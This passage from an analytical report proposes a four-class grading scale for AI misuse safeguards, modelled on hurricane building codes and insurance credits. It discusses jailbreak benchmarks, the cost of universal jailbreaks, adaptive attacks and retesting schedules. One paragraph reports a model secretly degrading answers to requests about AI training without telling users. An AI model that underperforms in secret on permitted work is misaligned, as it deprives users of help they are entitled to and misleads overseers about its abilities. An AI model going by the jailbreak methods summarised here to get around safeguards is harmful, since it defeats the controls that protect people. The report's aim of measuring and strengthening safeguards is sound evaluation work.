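A model's relative grade can change even when the model does not. If the reference rate is 10%, a model with a 5% rate is Very Good. If the next version of the benchmark uses a better reference model, with a rate of 4%, the same model becomes Good. A relative grade may suit a buyer comparing competing products, but a risk modeller would have to convert it back to a rate before using it.

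The automated judge is a larger concern. In validation against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those error rates can't apply to the benchmark, so they can't be used to correct its scores. If the judge flagged 37.9% of safe answers there, even a perfectly safe model would have an unsafe rate of 37.9%, but the average under attack was only 18.7%. The validation answers were presumably harder to judge.

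Maple and colleagues argue that comparing every model with the same reference removes part of the judge's error, though they acknowledge that errors may differ between models. But even when the judge's error rates are the same for every model, the errors don't cancel out. Suppose the true rates of unsafe answers are 10% for the reference and 2% for another model, and the judge catches every unsafe answer but also flags a tenth of the safe ones. The measured rates are then 19% and 11.8%. The second model's true rate is a fifth of the reference rate, which is Very Good, but its measured rate is about three fifths of the reference's, so it is graded Good.

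The Resilience Gap is also a poor measure of risk on its own. A model that gives unsafe answers 20% of the time with or without a jailbreak has a gap of zero. One that goes from 1% to 10% has a gap of nine points, yet it is safer in both conditions. The gap is better used to show what ordinary refusal tests miss. For violent crime, the average unsafe rate was 1.6% without a jailbreak, the lowest of all eleven types of harm, but 16.7% with one. In version 0.5, MLCommons found that none of 39 models did as well under attack as in ordinary safety tests.

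### The dispute over comparing models

The argument for a common scale is that companies otherwise describe their safeguards in their own terms. FAR.AI points out that companies usually compare a new model with their previous one. This can show improvement, but not whether the new model is secure or how it compares with a competitor's. Anthropic similarly argues for rating individual jailbreaks on a common scale, because developers and governments have no agreed way to describe their severity.

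Google DeepMind objected to FAR.AI's results when they came out in July 2026. Rohin Shah, who directs the company's work on the safety of advanced AI, said the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security" because jailbreaks differ in severity. Shah added that the company tests extensively for severe misuse and uses several layers of protection.

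Shah is right that the count treats all universal jailbreaks alike, and Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct. But their definition excludes jailbreaks that get only trivial help. A universal jailbreak has to succeed on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests, and only 36 of those are the simpler kind, so it must also succeed on at least 18 of the technical ones. FAR.AI also used the same attacks and requests for every model. Severity would reverse the ranking only if Gemini's jailbroken answers were so poor that they hardly mattered, and Google DeepMind has not published evidence of that. Shah's objection is a stronger reason to doubt the dollar figures as a measure of risk than to doubt that Gemini was easier to break than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

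A scale could answer the objection by reporting the cost of the cheapest jailbreak at each level of severity. Anthropic has proposed levels for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. According to SecurityBrief UK, the levels depend on how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond public tools, how broad the gain is, how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is to discover. For example, if a model cost $300 to break at a low level and $50,000 at a high one (both figures are invented), a risk modeller could use each cost with the harms it applies to.

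A more serious weakness is that both FAR.AI and MLCommons leave out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues omitted them because searching for such attacks for every request and model would cost too much. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, argues that widely used benchmarks understate the risk from repeated attacks because they test a single message. It suggests flagging any model whose results differ by more than 15 percentage points between testing conditions.

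FAR.AI's sensitivity tests don't show whether its ranking would be the same under adaptive attacks, because they reuse the results of the same 1,500 jailbreaks. Some evidence suggests that different attackers find the same weak points. Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of the red-teamer's jailbreaks and the random ones had a rank correlation of 0.93. But both sets used the same components, and neither could change in response to a refusal. Gray Swan tests newer models with attacks from its public contests and finds a different pattern. Attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded about twice as often in biology as in chemistry, and GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon were also weaker in biology. In FAR.AI's test, biology was the only domain in which Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 all resisted the jailbreaks. The models and methods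 both differ, so the contrast doesn't show which test is right, but it does mean that an analyst shouldn't combine a biology grade from one test with a chemistry grade from another.

Developers can also train their models against any published test. FAR.AI intends this for the Minimal Standard, because it wants developers to fix the weaknesses on its list. But training to the test is harmful when the test is meant to measure overall strength, because a model could learn to resist the listed attacks without becoming any harder to break with new ones.

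Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret for this reason, but took the underlying requests from a public practice set. Gray Swan keeps its test items private and collects new attacks through its contests. Secrecy makes independent checking harder, so MLCommons lets authorised auditors examine the full evidence.

Developers could also game a test by teaching a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside it is harmless. Three of the eight models in the MLCommons test gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues list this kind of refusal as one possible explanation, along with models failing to understand the disguised request and errors by the judge. Adding harmless requests in the same disguises would help distinguish these explanations. SecureBio sorts its biology prompts into three tiers: topics that models should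 restrict, topics that verified researchers should be able to discuss, and topics open to everyone. Evaluators can use the middle tier to test whether access checks let verified researchers through, which a plain refusal rate can't show.

### An illustrative four-class scale

The scale below combines evasion cost, monitoring and access checks by converting them all to time. All its values are invented. The total delay for a project is

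delay = jailbreaking time + (harmful requests × chance of catching each × time to replace a banned account)

Testers would measure the jailbreaking time with adaptive attacks allowed. The reference attacker is a novice working on a weapons project, as in the uplift model's example. To reach a class, a service must meet all three conditions for the relevant domain.

| Class | Total delay | Minimum chance of catching each harmful request | Minimum time to replace a banned account | Modifier |
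|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5 working days | None | None | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| 2 | 5 to 30 days | 2% | 1 hour | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| 3 | 30 to 120 days | 5% | 1 day | 0.14 to 0.71 |
| 4 | Over 120 days | 10% | 5 days | Under 0.52 |

The modifier is the share of AI-added harm that remains. The low end of each range assumes the longest delay in the class and attackers whose patience follows a single exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days. The high end assumes the shortest delay and the mixed group from the same example, in which a tenth of attackers are very patient. A service that meets a class's delay requirement but not the other conditions for that class would get a lower class, with a modifier calculated from the service's own delay.

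The ranges overlap because the class describes only the safeguard, while the modifier also depends on who is attacking. A Class 4 service could leave half the risk if its attackers are patient, which is more than the seventh that a Class 3 service could leave against impatient ones. Similarly, earthquake damage to a house depends on both its design level and how hard the ground shakes. Analysts should therefore record the delay next to the class and recalculate the modifier for the attackers they are considering. The table doesn't apply to cyberattacks that take only hours, which would need shorter delays and a different reference attacker.

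Few existing models could get a grade. *Security Stress Test* reports that low-skill attackers had a success rate of at least 98% in every domain on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which puts the model in Class 1. The better-defended model that AISI broke in just over 7 hours would also be in Class 1 based on jailbreaking time alone, although bans might raise its class. Claude Fable 5 would remain ungraded on FAR.AI's evidence because the test left out adaptive attacks. An "ungraded" label, like the separate code ISO uses for building departments, is better than guessing a model's class.

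Now take a hypothetical hosted model whose users must verify their identity, so that replacing a banned account takes five days. Its developer has concentrated on biology:

| | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking time | 25 days (range across testers: 15 to 40) | 1 day (range: half a day to 2 days) |
| Harmful requests in the project | 50 | 20 |
| Chance of catching each | 10% | 2% |
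| Average delay from bans | 50 × 10% × 5 = 25 days | 20 × 2% × 5 = 2 days |
| Total delay | 50 days | 3 days |
| Class | 3 | 1 |
| Modifier at that delay | 0.43 to 0.64 | 0.95 |

The spread between testers doesn't change either grade, since the total stays between 40 and 65 days in biology and below 5 days in chemistry. Averaging the two grades into a single Class 2 would understate the risk in chemistry and probably overstate it in biology.

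The biology grade depends on both the jailbreaking time and the time lost to bans. If someone published a universal biology jailbreak, the jailbreaking time would fall to almost nothing, but bans would still delay an attacker by 25 days. The service would drop to Class 2, with a modifier of 0.66 to 0.74. If attackers could also buy a stolen account in an hour, bans would add only five hours, and the service would fall to Class 1.

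## Checking the grades against outcomes and keeping them current

The modifiers in the four-class scale are invented. Even if the inputs were measured, someone would have to check that services with high grades suffer less misuse than those with low grades. Insurers were similarly unsure whether roof straps and shutters reduced damage, and there is now evidence from several hurricanes.

### Claims from real hurricanes

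Florida replaced its patchwork of local building codes with a statewide code in 2002, ten years after Hurricane Andrew exposed decades of poor construction. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) examined insured losses in the state from 2001 to 2010 and found that the code reduced windstorm losses by as much as 72%, and that each extra dollar of construction cost saved about six dollars in losses.

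The Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety (IBHS), an insurers' research body, studied a single storm, Hurricane Charley in 2004. Homes built to modern standards had 60% fewer claims than older homes, and their average claim was 42% smaller. Their loss per insured home was therefore about 77% lower (0.40 × 0.58 ≈ 0.23).

IBHS also runs FORTIFIED, a voluntary standard that goes beyond the code, with features such as a sealed roof deck. In a 2025 study, researchers at the University of Alabama compared claims on more than 40,000 insured homes in coastal Alabama after Hurricane Sally, a Category 2 storm in September 2020. Across their comparisons, FORTIFIED homes had 55 to 74% fewer claims, and the claims were 14 to 40% smaller.

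These results are measured, so they are much better evidence than agreement between models. But owners who pay for a FORTIFIED roof may also maintain their homes better, and their roofs are often newer than their neighbours'. The Sally figures also come from one moderate storm. If better construction moves the damage curve toward higher wind speeds, the percentage reduction will be smaller in a Category 5 hurricane.

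The studies were possible because the same storm hit thousands of strong and weak houses, and each claim belonged to a known address. For FORTIFIED homes, an independent evaluator had also checked the work before the storm. A FORTIFIED certificate lasts five years, and the owner needs another inspection to renew it.

### What Florida asks of modellers

Florida also checks the models that turn construction features into rates. Insurers that use a hurricane model to justify their rates must choose one that the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology has accepted, and they may not adjust its results. The commission's current rules, in *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025), include a separate standard, V-4, for mitigation measures and secondary characteristics.

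That standard has four forms. One gives the range of changes in damage from each feature, and another gives the underlying damage ratios and loss costs. The other two give differences in these figures, which in earlier editions were differences from the modeller's previously accepted version. The commission treats the two forms with damage ratios and loss costs as trade secrets, which its reviewers can examine without publishing.

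Earlier editions also required modellers to justify each feature's effect, alone and in combination, and to report it at several wind speeds. An AI evaluator could similarly report how much risk a safeguard leaves at several levels of attacker effort, alone and alongside the other safeguards. It could also report how the result differs from the previous version's, and show the working jailbreaks only to auditors.

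The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology also requires modellers to compare their results with real losses. Its 2025 forms include a validation against claims from Citizens, Florida's state-backed insurer. The Commission revises its standards every odd-numbered year, and its acceptance of a model expires. An insurer can use the model for at most 120 days after that.

### How Florida's credits went wrong

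Florida's insurance discounts for stronger houses show that a sound modifier can still produce bad prices. A 2002 modelling study estimated the relative losses of houses with different roofs, nails and shutters, and the state insurance regulator turned the estimates into a table of premium credits. The regulator revised the credits in 2007, and insurers adopted them. By 2010 the average premium had fallen 20%. Of the state's 210 insurers, 109 reported underwriting losses in one quarter of 2009, although they had suffered no hurricane losses the year before.

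RMS's *Study of Florida's Windstorm Mitigation Credits* (2010), written for the state's Department of Financial Services, found the relative losses in the 2002 study broadly consistent with RMS's own model. The problem was that insurers had to subtract the credits from a base rate meant for the average house, even though the credits measured each house against the weakest type, which made up 1% of homes.

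Suppose half the houses in a district are strong, with expected wind losses of $500 a year, and half are weak, with expected losses of $1,500. The average premium, ignoring expenses, is $1,000. A strong house has a third of a weak one's risk, so it gets a 67% credit. Applying the credit to $1,500 would give the correct premium of $500. If the insurer applies it to the $1,000 average instead, it charges $333 for a strong house and $1,000 for a weak one. It then collects an average of $667 per house to cover $1,000 of expected losses, even though the relative risks in its table are exactly right.

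An emergency rule initially prevented insurers from correcting this by raising the base rate. Later they could apply for an increase if they showed how much of the change in their portfolio came from houses becoming stronger and how much from better information about houses that were already strong. In practice that meant inspecting every house, which often cost too much.

Better information accounted for most of the change. RMS estimated that about 20% of homeowners had obtained an inspection but only 2% had strengthened their homes. The other inspected homeowners had reported features their houses already had. The inspections were voluntary and attracted owners of expensive, well-protected houses, so the results were a poor guide to other houses. The law also mentioned discounts but not surcharges, so premiums could only go down. RMS calculated that the average reduction could eventually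 reach 35% with almost no change in the risk.

RMS worked this out with a modelled statewide portfolio and acknowledged that other factors may have contributed to the insurers' losses. Poor inspections were another problem. Many of the homes that Citizens re-inspected, starting in 2010, lost some or all of their discounts.

All of these mistakes could recur with AI safeguards. If a service's modifier is 0.4 compared with an unprotected model, but the incident data come from a market whose average modifier is already 0.5, the correct multiplier for the market's rate is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Using 0.4 would make the estimate half what it should be.

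Grading a service for the first time doesn't make it safer either. If the market average is 0.6 and the 20% of services that volunteer for testing average 0.3, the other 80% must average 0.675. An analyst who lowers the estimate for the tested services has to raise it for the rest, or the overall estimate will fall just because someone ran a test. Untested services need their own label for the same reason. RMS asked Florida to stop recording "gable" and "unknown" roofs as one category, because the combined figure didn't show how much of the housing stock nobody had inspected.

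### The evidence an auditor would need

Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would have to see before accepting a company's claim that restricted access reduces risk. The table compares their list with public evidence.

| Evidence | What an auditor would measure | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Share of impostors accepted | OpenAI describes its vetted cyber programme without an error rate |
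| Monitoring | Share of realistic misuse that gets past it | Descriptions of the systems, and some outside tests of filters |
| Jailbreak resistance | Time, cost and success rate of attacks | Results from AISI, FAR.AI, Gray Swan and others |
| Account compromise | How often attackers take over legitimate accounts | Individual cases from Anthropic, but no rate |
| Security of model weights | Whether intruders or insiders could steal them | OpenAI lists its controls without test results |
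| Indirect access | How often banned users get in through resellers | Individual cases from Anthropic, but no rate |

Jailbreak resistance has by far the most public evidence, but trusted access, the strongest protection in Anterola and colleagues' estimates, depends mainly on the other rows.

The system card for GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released in April 2026, is typical. It describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about cybersecurity and a second model that decides whether to block the answer. Accounts that reach a risk threshold may go to human reviewers, who can restrict or ban them. An auditor could measure each step by using test accounts and counting how many get through.

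The tests would have to be large. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting admits 1% of the least skilled attackers. By the rule of three, an auditor would need about 300 attempts by realistic impostors, with no acceptances, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1%. Ten attempts would establish very little. As Anterola and colleagues note for a different test, 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

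### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Two episodes from 2026 show how quickly the evidence behind a grade can go out of date. The first began on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners doing defensive security work.

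Someone claimed almost at once to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic said the jailbreak was not real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Separately, Amazon researchers found that they could prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it sent Anthropic an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it suspended access for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern.

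Anthropic then tested how much the bypass would help an attacker. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. On Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks, a technique that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide scores zero, whatever its other features.

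The company nevertheless trained a new filter against the technique. Anthropic reports that the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also says that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

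Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in describing the bypass as minor, but its comparison with other models is specific enough for outsiders to repeat.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) correctly describes the 99% figure as the share of cases in which the filter blocks that one technique. The figure measures a repair and doesn't indicate how long an expert would take to find a different technique.

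The dates also matter for FAR.AI's results, because Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, after the filter had changed. Their minimum of $14,200 for breaking the safeguards therefore applies to the July version, and the June version may not have done as well.

### GPT-5.5's six-hour jailbreak

In the second episode, AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before launch. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify the final configuration, because the version it received for retesting had a configuration error.

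OpenAI also hired outside red-teamers and reports that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had found and verified. As with Fable 5, this shows that the company fixed known faults.

Later evidence doesn't settle whether the repairs worked. In the week of June 29, Timm and colleagues tried their 1,500 ready-made attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. The repairs may be the reason, but the original version might have passed FAR.AI's test too, because that test used fixed attacks, while AISI's experts could adapt theirs as they went.

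On the four-class scale, six hours of jailbreaking time would put the tested version in Class 1 unless bans added several days. The launch version should have been ungraded because the old result no longer described it and no independent tester had produced a new one. A better rule is to withdraw the grade after a repair and assign a new one only when testers have searched for a fresh jailbreak, preferably including some people who didn't find the first.

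### Why a grade expires

Safeguards can weaken when a company replaces a model with a newer one. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 only two weeks apart, and with their random search they found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5. The newer version improved in biology but not in the other four domains. An analyst who kept using the old grades would have been too pessimistic about biology and too optimistic about some of the other domains.

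Many of the jailbreaks in this comparison share components, so a higher count may reflect several variants of one idea. The comparison supports the claim that Grok 4.5 was no stronger in those four domains, but it is less reliable for estimating how much weaker it was.

A model can also change without getting a new name. In August 2026, OpenAI published a separate safety card for an update to GPT-5.6 that included a section on jailbreaks. Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology filters after launch. Some changes are hard for a tester to notice. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes how Fable 5 at first degraded its answers, without telling users, when they asked for help with training advanced AI models. After complaints, Anthropic switched to openly passing those requests to a weaker model. A red-teamer testing the earlier version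 could have mistaken a degraded answer for the model's best.

A safeguard can weaken even if the company changes nothing, because jailbreaks spread. It can also stay just as strong but prevent less harm once freely available tools can do the work it blocks, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example.

### Insurers and regulators

Regulators have begun to ask for safeguard testing but have not set a pass mark. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaking and retraining, but the companies that sign it judge how much resistance is enough. California's SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own published safety framework, not for missing a common standard. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a shared minimum would be "verifiable now but not yet enforceable", because no existing law lets an authority compel the necessary audits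 across companies.

The order against Fable 5 is the clearest case of a government acting on a safeguard failure. The government announced no threshold that Fable 5 had missed or would have to meet, so the order was not a graded requirement. Anthropic has since voluntarily offered the US government earlier access to its models and safeguards for testing, and has proposed a common, voluntary industry standard.

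Some insurers already test AI systems before covering them. Munich Re has sold cover for poorly performing AI since 2018 and does a technical examination of the product first. AIUC, an American start-up, launched a standard for AI agents in 2025 that combines insurance with outside tests, repeated at least quarterly. These policies mainly protect businesses against faults in the AI they sell or use, and were not designed for the damage that strangers might do with a jailbroken chatbot. Public descriptions include what the insurers test but not how much a result changes the premium, so an analyst can't compare their practice with Florida's table of credits.

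Other insurers prefer to avoid the risk. In January 2026 ISO, which also grades building departments, introduced optional wording that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers that use this exclusion don't need to estimate how good the safeguards are.

### When to test again

How often to retest depends on how quickly grades go out of date. Suppose a service has a 5% chance each month that someone publishes a universal jailbreak for it, which would make its grade out of date. The chance that this has happened is 14% after three months and 46% after a year. At 20% a month, the figures are 49% and 93%. These monthly rates are invented, as nobody has published measured ones. A five-year certificate is reasonable for a roof, but an AI grade is likely to last even one year only if the monthly chance of a published jailbreak is very low.

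Analysts can include this decay in the modifier. The biology service in the previous section had a modifier of 0.43 with impatient attackers, rising to 0.66 after a published jailbreak. If the chance of a jailbreak being published is 5% a month and the developer never repairs the fault, the expected modifier is 0.46 after three months and 0.54 after twelve.

A calendar alone would miss sudden changes, so the schedule below adds triggers. Its intervals are suggestions based on judgement.

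| Trigger | What to do | Grade in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Full test in every domain | Ungraded |
| Changed filter or refusal training | Try old jailbreaks, search for new ones and check harmless requests | Ungraded in the affected domains |
| Changed identity checks or bans | Repeat the test of how long it takes to replace an account | Recalculate with the most cautious plausible time |
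| Confirmed universal jailbreak | Repair it, then run a fresh search | Recalculate at once with no jailbreaking time |
| New attack method published | Try it within a week | Unchanged unless it works |
| Evidence of many stolen accounts | Estimate the price and waiting time for one | Recalculate the delay from bans |
| Open-weight model with the same capability | Recalculate the harm that the service adds | Unchanged |
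| Three months without a full test | Full test with a fixed budget of expert hours | Expires |

Minor jailbreaks should not trigger a full test, because evaluators would then have little time for other work. Anthropic's severity scale could provide the cut-off, but a company shouldn't be the only judge of jailbreaks in its own product.

The budget in the last row needs to stay the same from one test to the next, because a bigger search can find a jailbreak that was there all along. Companies can run automated tests between full tests. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on AI chips to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and said it would keep searching after release and retest each reported jailbreak after repairing it. This is a good way to find faults early, but the number of hours doesn't measure safeguard strength, for the same reason that the length of a search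 by human testers doesn't.

### What incident data can validate

The closest AI equivalent of a hurricane testing a building's grade is the public's continual effort to break the models. Anthropic runs a programme through which researchers can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and other companies pay for similar reports. If grades track safeguard strength, people should take longer to find the first confirmed universal jailbreak of a highly graded model. Analysts would have to adjust for how many people were trying, since an obscure model may last for months only because nobody tried to break it. Models that remain unbroken should stay in the comparison as right-censored cases.

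Data on common crimes could test whether the grades predict misuse. Suppose a company introduces a new filter in some regions a month before others. If it confirms 1,000 fraud projects under the old filter and 700 in a comparable group under the new one, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Such a comparison is ethical only when both groups already have adequate protection, which rules it out for biological weapons.

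Raw incident counts can move in the opposite direction from actual misuse. Suppose a company halts some misuse and improves its monitoring, so the number of harmful projects falls from 1,000 to 700 while the share it detects rises from 10% to 20%. Recorded incidents would rise from 100 to 140. To interpret such counts, an analyst needs a separate estimate of the detection rate, such as one from planted test accounts.

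The 19-day suspension of Fable 5, a leading model, provides limited evidence of how often attackers switch models. The model had been public for only three days, so attackers had little time to come to depend on it.

For the rarest and worst harms, incident data can't validate a grade soon enough to be useful. Suppose experts think that an unprotected service would contribute to one catastrophe every ten years on average, and that its safeguards halve the rate. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 37% without the safeguards and 61% with them, so such a decade would be only weak evidence that the safeguards work. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in ten years would take about 30 years without a catastrophe, and the service would have replaced its model many times by then.
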